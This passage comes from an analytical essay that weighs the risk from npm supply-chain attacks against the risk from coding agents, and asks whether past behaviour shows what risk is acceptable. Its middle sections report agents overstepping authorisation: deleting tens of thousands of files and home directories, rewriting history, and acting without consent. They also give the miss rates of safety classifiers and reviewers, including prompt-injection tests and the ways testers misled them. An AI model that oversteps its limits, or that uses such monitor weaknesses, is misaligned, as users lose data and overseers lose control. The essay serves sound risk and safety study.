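| Build server, one fresh install an hour | certain |

People don't install packages at random times. The malicious version was online from 9:21 a.m. to 12:15 p.m. in Tokyo, but from 1:21 to 4:15 a.m. in London. Two developers in different time zones with the same habits and packages could therefore have had very different chances of infection.

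The first factor is harder to estimate. Attackers hijacked LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack within seven weeks, and ChainDrop followed in August, but few developers depend on all of the affected packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports how often people normally install those packages, not how many installs fetched a malicious version. Wiz found that two packages accounted for over 60% of reported infections in the November worm, so an average over one year depends heavily on which packages attackers happened to capture.

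The last factor is almost unknown. Victims don't have to report unused stolen keys, and they may never discover the misuse of others. At best, the evidence shows that if a developer makes one fresh install a day, and attackers hijack one of the developer's packages for three hours that year, the developer has about a 12% chance of installing malware. How often that leads to a serious loss is unknown.

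An employer could estimate the risk to its own staff more accurately by checking its install logs against the times when malicious versions were online. It would then know how many of its machines had fetched the malware, though it would still have to estimate the losses. The dependency benchmark for developers in general has no numerical value yet, so nobody can show that a particular agent's risk is above or below it.

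### Who weighed the risk of install scripts?

Using the benchmark also means assuming that developers judged this risk to be worth taking. For install scripts, however, the recorded judgement came from npm, the company that then ran the registry.

CERT/CC (2016), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that a worm could spread through npm's install scripts. The disclosure attached to the warning describes a worm that adds itself to every package its victim owns and publishes each one as a "bugfix" release, so that other projects pick it up automatically. ChainDrop did much the same ten years later. According to the disclosure's calculation for its test case, the PhoneGap project, the worm could infect the project by compromising just one of 276 people.

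npm didn't dispute that such a worm was possible. In a statement that CERT/CC published with the warning, it wrote that it had made a decision "balancing security against utility" and would keep the feature. Packages use install scripts for legitimate work such as compiling code for a particular computer, and npm argued that any measure short of disabling them would become a cat-and-mouse game. It planned to contain a worm by halting all publishing and reverting infected packages to their last good versions. On its blog, npm said that the usefulness of install scripts outweighed the risk of worms, and called this a trade-off that it would keep under review.

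This was a reasonable position in 2016, when the worm was hypothetical. But npm was weighing the risk for millions of people, most of whom never saw the argument. The disclosure says that most npm users install packages "without thinking". It cites no survey, but few users had probably read a vulnerability note before running a command that tutorials tell them to run.

Developers could turn install scripts off with npm's "ignore-scripts" setting. Someone who knew about the setting, understood the danger and left scripts on can fairly be said to have accepted the risk. However, the setting applied to every package, so turning it on also broke packages that needed their scripts to work. Nobody knows how many developers considered the setting and decided against it. Because scripts ran by default, leaving them on is weak evidence that a developer chose the risk.

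### The benchmark moved

npm reversed the default on 8 July 2026. Robert calls it the first break in sixteen years of running dependencies' install scripts automatically. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), from the company that now owns npm, announced that version 12 runs these scripts only if the project explicitly allows them. It also stops fetching dependencies from arbitrary web addresses or directly from code repositories unless the user permits it.

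pnpm, a rival package manager for JavaScript, had blocked install scripts by default since January 2025, and in April 2026 it added a 24-hour wait before installing any new release. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, links npm's change to the preceding year of attacks, noting that almost every worm and credential stealer to hit the registry since late 2025 had run at install time. The trade-off that npm had promised to keep under review now came out the other way.

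Dependency risk is hard to use as a fixed limit because it can change when developers' behavior does not. Suppose an employer had approved an agent on 7 July because it seemed no riskier than installing packages with npm's default settings. If the employer upgraded npm the next day, the benchmark would fall, and the same agent might then exceed it. In September 2025, the first Shai-Hulud worm raised the benchmark by making an ordinary install more dangerous, even for people who had changed nothing about how they worked. That increase does not seem to show that developers had become willing to accept more risk, so it is a poor reason to let agents take more.

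The new default also reaches people gradually. When ChainDrop appeared on 4 August, it still relied on a script that ran before installation, which makes sense only if its creators expected many machines to be running older versions or other tools that allowed such scripts. Microsoft advised those affected to upgrade to npm 12, among other steps. So for some time, "the risk developers already take" will describe at least two groups with different levels of protection.

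A defender of the benchmark can reply that install scripts were only part of the risk. Developers install a package to use it, so its code will eventually run even if npm runs no install script. npm warned in 2016 that a malicious package could still do damage once a program loaded it.

On 14 July, six days after npm 12 came out, attackers published five malicious versions of packages from the AsyncAPI project, according to Microsoft (2026). None had install scripts, and the malware started when a program imported the package, so blocking scripts didn't stop it. It gave the attackers remote control of the machine, although its credential-stealing component was switched off in that version. One of the packages, @asyncapi/specs, had also been among the two biggest sources of infection in the November worm.

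A substantial risk remains, and developers still take it, but it is smaller than the old one and easier to avoid. A security specialist quoted by ReversingLabs points out that install scripts run automatically for every package in the dependency tree, whereas malware that runs later is limited to the packages a program loads. A developer can also load a package for the first time inside a container with no valuable credentials.

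Waiting to install new releases helps with both kinds of malware. The malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM were each online for under three hours, so a one-day delay would have kept them off a developer's machine. PyPI recommends waiting three days, except for urgent security fixes. Delays work less well against malware that goes unnoticed for months, like the eight packages in Arghire's report, but they would have prevented most of the exposure in the attacks that reached the most people. Developers who keep installing packages now that these protections are available have not thereby endorsed the level of risk that existed before them.

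npm 12 may eventually produce better evidence of what developers choose. npm's documentation explains that a project now records which packages may run install scripts, and that each approval normally applies only to the version the developer reviewed. Someone could study those records to see which scripts people allow once they have to decide. The same documentation describes a command that approves every pending script at once, though, and a developer facing a broken build has an obvious reason to use it.

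## How often do agent commands cause harm, and how well are they checked?

Researchers have measured the risk from agents more closely than the risk from packages, but most of their work concerns the miss rate. This is the easiest factor to measure, because a company can show a reviewer some dangerous commands and count how many get through. Finding out how often agents propose such commands in ordinary work is much harder.

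### Anthropic's first tests of its classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic published test results for a classifier that blocks agent actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, which Anthropic treated as harmless. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about 9, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

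Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number" because agents had really tried to run those commands. But the set includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be better or worse at catching those.

The miss rate is also partly a design choice. The classifier has a quick first stage that either allows an action or flags it, and a slower second stage that reasons about the flagged actions. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage more than doubles the miss rate, but for a developer whose agent submits 100,000 harmless actions a year, it would cut the number wrongly blocked from 8,500 to 400. The second stage may therefore be worth adding on a laptop but not on a payroll server.

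In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

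### Ambiguous requests

Consent is harder to judge when a request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts that asked an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they stated the request, how many objects it might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule determined which objects the user had authorised the agent to touch. These sat beside similar objects that the agent had to leave alone.

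The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of these, a miss rate of 81.0% (confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), including some of a type that the classifier doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so a stricter setting alone would not have solved the problem. An AI model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

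Ji and colleagues say their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work. That seems right, but it also means that a miss rate measured on one kind of work may not hold for another. A developer who gives vague instructions on a shared system may face conditions closer to Ji and colleagues' stress test.

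The classifier also made little difference to the share of tasks the same model completed safely, which was 29.7% in bypass mode and 32.8% in auto mode.

Another outside comparison, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat larger benefit. It used 682 tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to a specific harm, such as a leaked password. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. However, the study used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and the agent without approval ran in a different harness, so the comparison tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

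Wu and colleagues also built a reviewer that runs each command in an isolated container and then judges what it did. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state. When they replaced Anthropic's classifier in Claude Code with this reviewer, the share of tasks with harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Some of the classifier's misses therefore probably come from judging a command by its text, and a better text-based classifier might still miss them.

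### People and the classifier on the same commands

People who review commands themselves, instead of leaving it to the classifier, also miss dangerous ones. To measure how often, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study published in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

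The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Auto mode missed 116 commands in total, so the testers caught about 5% of them. Adding one of these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

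There are several reasons to be careful with these results:

- Anthropic makes the classifier, and it commissioned the study.
- The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files or passwords of their own to lose. Someone paid to finish a task may approve whatever keeps it moving.
- Each tester saw one planted command. The study therefore can't distinguish a small group of consistently careful people from a large group who are occasionally careful.
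- The planted command replaced a prompt that the work had produced, so it may have looked out of place. That would help a classifier that compares commands with the user's request. Real overeager actions grow out of the task and may be harder to spot.
- Anthropic didn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but some of it could be because testers who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. The classifier's miss rate was 11%, compared with 17% in March, but the two rates come from different sets of commands, so they don't show that the classifier improved.

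Even so, these objections can't easily explain such a large gap between people and the classifier. Even if developers guarding their own files caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss most of them.

People check commands much better when they know there is something to find. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over 40,000 plays produced 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were attacks, and players missed roughly a third of these even though they knew to expect some.

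Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete the whole disk, but 35.0% of those that overstepped the task by reading files such as stored cloud credentials. They also refused safe commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which is routine because the project's tools can recreate it. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

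The testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and the players missed about 33%. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group expected, since a developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has little reason to suspect the next one. But the two groups also saw different commands, and the players differed from the testers in having chosen to play a game about security. The game's author doesn't present it as an academic study.

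Human review therefore has no single miss rate to use as a standard. The players' rate shows roughly how alert people perform under time pressure, and the testers' rate may be closer to what happens in ordinary use. An employer who relies on permission prompts would need some reason to think its staff resemble the players.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Trębacz and colleagues report OpenAI's own figures for the reviewer in Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions resulting from prompt injection, so it missed 9.7% and 0.7% respectively.

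The second rate depends heavily on what counts as an attack. The rate covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose by a factor of 14, to 9.8%. The company says the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

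People testing the reviewer also found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI's documentation warns that the reviewer is not a deterministic security guarantee. The reviewer's narrow scope also limits what the figures cover. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their benchmarks happen inside the workspace, so they would never reach the reviewer under Codex's default sandbox.

Anthropic had two outside organisations attack its classifier. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic cautions against treating the 7% as the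 miss rate for real work.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. If all 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4%. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit is about 4%. The attacks also came from work against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker able to practise on the current models might do better.

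The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because there was almost nothing for it to stop. In bypass mode, with no safeguards beyond the models themselves, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Willison, who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

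### How often agents overstep on harmless tasks

A miss rate matters only when an agent tries something dangerous. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when the user asks for something harmless. It reports about 7,500 runs of OverEager-Bench, a benchmark of 500 scenarios, across four products and six models with permission checks switched off.

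Each scenario has a safe way to finish the task and at least one trap. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is the only copy of a production system's credentials. An agent that deletes all five has finished the task and destroyed the credentials. Fixed rules decided whether each run had overstepped, and on average about 10.8% had. The researchers tried three of the models in every product:

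| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 25 times as often in the Claude Code harness as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands more often stopping to ask before continuing. This doesn't seem to have made OpenHands less useful, since it completed 74.8% of tasks compared with Claude Code's 69.9%, although the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. If the result holds up, the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model, and a limit based only on a list of approved models would leave out much of the risk.

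Clear instructions probably help too, but it is hard to say by how much. In 76 selected scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that stated what the user consented to raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. Across the broader benchmark, the effect with GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

Vague requests produce much higher rates. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 2,208 versions of software and server maintenance requests, most of which left out something the agent needed to know. They switched off approval prompts. In the runs where the agent acted, it touched the wrong object or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model.

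None of these percentages estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Qu and colleagues built a trap into every scenario and kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would trigger more traps than a careful one. Most ordinary tasks have no such trap. For example, most folders that need tidying don't contain the only copy of a password. People who checked 50 runs also found that about a quarter of those the rules had marked as overeager were not, and these false alarms all came from one type of scenario. Benchmarks like these are better for comparing products than for predicting what will happen to a particular developer.

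### What happens in real sessions

The closest available figure to a rate of harm in ordinary work comes from public logs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They used an AI model to find episodes in which a user objected to something the agent did, and kept 16,118 episodes after a second check.

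In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was the user's wasted effort and lost trust. In 1,361 episodes, the agent damaged something that was easy to repair. In 11, the damage was hard to reverse, for example when an agent finalised a software release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

That is about one hard-to-reverse episode per 1,900 sessions. At 500 sessions a year, an invented but plausible number, a developer would have one such episode roughly every four years. This is the only figure here that comes close to a yearly risk, and it is based on 11 cases.

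The count includes only harm that a user noticed and complained about in the chat, so it would not include a quietly stolen key. The logs also come from developers who made their sessions public, and they may differ from developers working on private company systems. The severity labels are weak too, since the AI model's label matched the experts' 64% of the time in a check of 100 episodes. If 1% of the "easily repaired" cases were actually hard to reverse, the number of hard-to-reverse cases would rise from 11 to about 25.

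Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user message fell over the period, but the agent broke an explicit instruction in a growing share of them. Their analysis ends in April 2026, so it mostly predates the models and default settings that developers use now.

Anthropic has more recent data from Claude Code, covering May and June 2026. It used a model to grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged from accounts that had agreed to share data. A grade of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

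The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what fraction of all sessions the pipeline flags, so 6.3% is not the chance of serious harm per session. The 6.3% would amount to 63 sessions per million if the pipeline flags one session in 1,000, or 630 per million if it flags one in 100. Harmful sessions that the pipeline missed would add to either total.

Even the comparison between the two modes is uncertain, because the pipeline may not flag them equally often. With invented numbers, two equally dangerous modes could produce exactly the percentages that Anthropic reported:

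| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions, including all the harmful ones | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made the pipeline more likely to flag a session. Developers also choose their mode to suit the work. If they keep manual approval for production systems, as Anthropic advises, manual sessions will have more opportunities to cause production-level harm, however carefully people check the commands. The August experiment is better evidence that auto mode catches more, because people and the classifier were tested on the same commands.

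### Deletions that users reported

News reports can't supply a rate either, but they show what the losses look like. In September 2026, a developer said Claude Code had deleted more than 48,000 of his working files (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to copy the files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

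Ten of the developer's eleven tasks went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test area containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to his working files. While clearing the area, the agent followed the pointers and deleted what they led to. It deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. It then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

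The deletion also destroyed most of his means of recovery. Git, which records a project's history, could still list thousands of file names but had lost the contents needed to restore the files. A history kept on the same disk protects against a bad edit, but not against an agent that can delete the history too. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and many people who replied to it blamed the developer for poor working practices.

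In two cases from August, an agent deleted a user's home directory, which normally holds personal files and settings. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a loss that followed a clash between two variables in a command. Anthropic's safety system had switched the session to another model, Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error.

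All three look like honest mistakes about how much a command would affect. To catch them, a reviewer would have needed to know where a folder pointed or what value a variable held, which the text of a command often doesn't show. Cases like these reach the news because the losses are dramatic. Comparing them with package attacks would also require knowing the permission mode, the state of the backups and how many similar tasks caused no harm.

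Near misses also don't show how often agents would cause harm if nothing stopped them. Anthropic says that auto mode stopped one of the company's own agents from killing processes across roughly two thousand containers and deleting resources whose loss would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The incident does show that the classifier can prevent a very expensive accident.

### The missing number

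Comparing agents with packages requires a count of the harmful actions agents carry out per developer-year, broken down by severity. The count must include actions that a reviewer wrongly allowed and actions that no reviewer saw. None of the tests, logs or incident reports provides this count.

A reviewer's refusal may be a false alarm, so refusal rates are not a reliable estimate of how many actions are dangerous. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests. The reviewer also refused 0.9% of the real requests of this kind that OpenAI had compared with users' own approvals. That rate alone would produce 6 or 7 refusals in 720 requests, so the snapshot could contain several dangerous actions or none.

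Blocks at Gusto, the payroll company, are just as hard to interpret. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. If the classifier still wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in March, about 10% of sessions in which it reviewed 26 harmless actions would include a block, even if no agent tried anything dangerous.

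To measure harm directly, researchers would take a random sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones, and have people check what the agent changed. To show with 95% confidence that serious losses occur less than once per 1,000 developer-years, they would have to examine about 3,000 developer-years and find no serious losses. That is about 1.1 million developers working for one day. Only the largest agent makers are likely to have logs on that scale. They would still have to wait after the sampled day, because a stolen password may cause no visible harm until someone uses it.

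## Does past behaviour show what risk is acceptable?

Suppose researchers measured both risks and found that packages and agents each cause one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years. An employer who approved agents on that basis would still be assuming that the risk developers accept is an acceptable one. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they do, without asking them. The best-known attempt to apply it to dangerous technology is more than fifty years old, and most of the faults critics found in it also affect the comparison with packages.

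### Starr's accident records

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in the journal *Science*. He wanted a rule governments could use to decide how much risk to allow from large technologies such as nuclear power. He took accident statistics for familiar activities, expressed each risk as deaths per hour of exposure, put a dollar value on the benefit to the average person, and looked for a pattern relating risk to benefit.

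*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes Starr's two stated assumptions, that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths technology causes, and that the preferences behind those records are "sufficiently enduring to permit their use for predictive purposes". *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) identifies a more basic assumption, that society has arrived by trial and error at an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit in each activity. Without that assumption, accident records show which risks people took but not whether they were right to take them.

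Starr reported three results:

- For the same benefit, the public accepts voluntary risks (skiing, for example) about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones (such as food preservatives).
- Acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial may be eight times as dangerous.
- The death rate from disease seems to be a yardstick for other risks. Car travel had become safer as it spread, and once nearly everyone travelled by car its risk had settled just below the risk from disease. Starr thought this probably reflected a true judgement by society.

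He called these "interesting points" and added caveats. Otway and Cohen complain that people who cited him often dropped the caveats and treated the numbers as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

In a 1970 newspaper column, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worked out a limit this reasoning could produce. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station, and took that figure as the risk society had accepted in exchange for electricity. If an accident at a nuclear plant caused 10 fatal cancers, a plant that had such an accident every two and a half years would cause as many deaths per year as the conventional one. The owners would want far fewer accidents than that, but only to protect their investment. Lederberg hoped that nobody seriously reasoned this way. He also pointed out that the calculation left out injuries to unborn children and genetic damage,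 and that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500.

### The same data, fitted again

Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's analysis using his data, starting with miners' pay, one of his two sources for the cube law. Starr had found that accident rates in mining rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage. But miners would earn most of that wage even if the job were safe. Otway and Cohen estimated this basic wage at about $2.00 an hour in 1967 and subtracted it. The remainder, the pay for danger, rose roughly in proportion to the accident rate.

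If risk is proportional to the extra pay for danger, it can still appear to rise with roughly the cube of the total wage. Suppose a safe job pays $2.00 an hour, one mine pays $2.50 and a second mine pays $3.50. The extra pay for danger is then $0.50 at the first mine and $1.50 at the second. If the second mine is three times as dangerous, the risk and the extra pay have both tripled. But the total wage is only 40% higher, so a comparison of risk with total wages gives an exponent of about 3.3.

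Wages also depended on things other than danger. Larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents. In a 1971 study cited by Otway and Cohen, Connoly and Mazur added other kinds of mining and more American states. They concluded that the data didn't justify inferring any general relationship.

Starr's other source was a graph of activities across society, with one line for voluntary risks and another for involuntary ones. The involuntary line had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr assigned natural hazards no benefit, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen dropped that point and used a computer to find the best-fitting curves.

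| Relationship | Exponent | If the benefit doubles, accepted risk is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's law | 3 | 8 |
| Voluntary activities, refitted | 1.8 | about 3.5 |
| Involuntary activities, refitted | about 6 | about 64 |

The refitted exponents aren't better laws than the cube law. Otway and Cohen say the data don't really justify fitting curves at all, and that they did it only to test the cube law impartially. Three points are too few because a line has two unknowns, its slope and its height, which leaves only one spare piece of information for judging the fit. A standard 95% confidence interval then extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 in a large sample. If the standard error on the exponent of 6 were only 1 (an invented figure), the interval would run from about −7 to 19, and a negative exponent would mean that people accept *less*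 risk when they get more benefit.

The 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks doesn't hold up either, because a single ratio can describe the distance between two lines on Starr's graph only if they are parallel, and the refitted lines cross. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, a 1,000-fold gap at one level of benefit would disappear at a level about five times higher. Otway and Cohen think that choice and personal control do matter to people, but they call any particular number speculative.

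Even the position of each point depended on debatable choices. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen estimated about $100 from the output of the utilities industry, but don't say which figure is right. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, this tenfold disagreement about benefit becomes a thousandfold disagreement about acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

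As for the disease yardstick, car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income grew about fourfold. People may have started driving mainly because they could afford cars, rather than because the risk fell.

Packages supply only one point for a graph like Starr's, and nobody knows how much risk that point represents. Even if the risk were measured perfectly, one point doesn't determine a slope, so an employer couldn't work out how much more risk to allow for an agent that is twice as useful. Under the three exponents in the table, the allowed risk would be 3.5, 8 or 64 times as high.

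### People accept options

Better data would have fixed some of these problems, but the main objection in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* would stand even if Starr's data had been perfect. Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and two colleagues published this critical guide in 1980 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They used the term "bootstrapping" for methods that derive the standard for new risks from the risks society already lives with. They objected that people accept options rather than risks. Each option brings a risk along with its benefits, its costs and whatever else it involves, and whether someone takes it depends on what else is available.

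Suppose a package saves a developer $2,000 of work but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 loss (these numbers are invented). The expected loss is $100, so the package is worth $1,900 to someone who cares only about the average outcome. Writing the code by hand would save nothing, so the developer installs the package. An observer records that the developer accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk.

Then a safer way to install the same package appears. It costs $10 in delay and cuts the chance of the loss to 1 in 10,000. This option is worth $1,980, so the developer switches to it. The developer would no longer accept the 1-in-1,000 risk, even though the old option's risk and benefit and the developer's preferences are all unchanged. The observer therefore couldn't have discovered a fixed level of acceptable risk, because there never was one.

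Likewise, if a sandbox makes the agent ten times safer with little downside, running the agent without one is a poor choice, even if its risk without the sandbox equals that of packages. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) later used this point to criticize regulators' habit of accepting any risk below some small size. He argued that nobody should judge a risk apart from the benefits of the technology that creates it.

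### What developers knew, and what else they could do

The guide lists several reasons why people may tolerate a level of risk they would not endorse. They may not know about the risk, they may have no better option, or the harm may fall on somebody else. The method also favours the status quo and ignores how risks add up. These objections don't all weaken the comparison with packages equally.

**Ignorance** is the main reason past behaviour is a poor guide to acceptable risk. *Decision Making for Low Probability Events* (Kunreuther, 1982) gives the example of seat belts. Fewer than 20% of people in private cars in the United States wore them, although every car had them and motor accidents killed 47,700 people in 1977. Laboratory research suggested that many people felt an accident was too unlikely to worry about, whereas a strict reading of revealed preference would imply that non-wearers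 valued a little comfort more than the protection. Developers who never changed npm's setting for install scripts may also have thought harm was too unlikely to worry about, or may not have known the setting existed.

Trial and error can correct this kind of mistake, but only if people notice the errors. *Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) observes that a typical worker has about a 3-in-100 chance each year of an injury that costs a day's work, so anyone who watches their colleagues can form some idea of the danger. A developer whose cloud key leaks may never learn of it, let alone trace it to an install three weeks earlier. The paper adds that society may never find out how risky a process is, because the process changes before anyone has enough experience of it. The risk of installing packages changed several times within a year as new worms appeared and npm reversed its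 default. It is hard to see how developers could have found the optimum by experience in that time.

**The lack of alternatives** was a serious problem for the benchmark, but it is becoming less so. When npm's setting could block only every install script or none, developers' behaviour showed mainly that they preferred npm as it was to having no packages. That is very little evidence of what level of risk they found acceptable. Their choices with the newer controls will be more informative.

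**Bias towards the status quo** can count against the benchmark or for it. The guide objects that using existing risks as the standard carries past neglect into new decisions. If nobody spent much effort on making package registries safe, the standard allows agents to be equally unsafe. Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe a bias in people rather than in the method. They say people put too high a value on preventing any increase in a risk from its present level, and their governments often regulate new technologies much more strictly than old ones. This supports the benchmark, since an employer's double standard about agents and packages may come from this bias.

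### Whose choice is it?

Starr's split between voluntary and involuntary risks was too crude to support a number, but it does matter who chose a risk. Lederberg's example suggests a practical test, which is whether people can reduce the risk themselves. He could make electricity safer in his home than it was for the average person by paying for good wiring, looking after his appliances and teaching his family about the dangers. What he was willing to spend on this showed what the safety was worth to him. He had no comparable way to protect himself from a nuclear plant, and wrote that he was "not sure where I could emigrate".

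A developer working alone on a personal laptop is in the same position as Lederberg at home. They can pin package versions, wait before updating, run the agent in a container or go without it. If they know roughly what can go wrong, the risk to their own files is voluntary. The risk becomes less voluntary when an employer requires the agent or sets deadlines that nobody could meet without one.

Clicking through a warning is weak evidence that someone knows what can go wrong. Kunreuther mentions a man who slipped on wet grass and lost part of his foot to a power mower. He won $6,000 even though the manual warned against mowing wet grass and the manufacturer argued that reading it would have prevented the accident.

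The employer also has a choice, provided it knows that its staff are running agents and in which mode. But its risk differs from the one each developer sees. Kunreuther points out that an event can look improbable to one party and likely to another. At one serious loss per 1,000 developer-years, a developer would probably never have one in a whole career. A company with 2,000 developers should expect two a year, and if the losses are independent, it has about an 86% chance of at least one that year. A developer's relaxed attitude may therefore be reasonable for the developer but a bad guide for the company.

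Zeckhauser and Viscusi also ask whether someone who decides on another person's behalf should copy that person's errors. If developers habitually run code they haven't read because they underestimate the danger, a toolmaker who sets the default to match their habits builds that underestimate into the product.

**Customers** whose records are on the machine, or in a database it can reach, usually have no choice about the risk. They don't know which packages the company installs or which agent it runs. They can't pay extra for more careful engineering, and they may not be able to leave, especially if the company handles their wages or medical records. They get some benefit, perhaps through lower prices or faster fixes, but the developer and the employer get most of it first.

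Other developers are exposed too. When a worm steals one maintainer's publishing token, it infects strangers who took no part in the decision to install anything.

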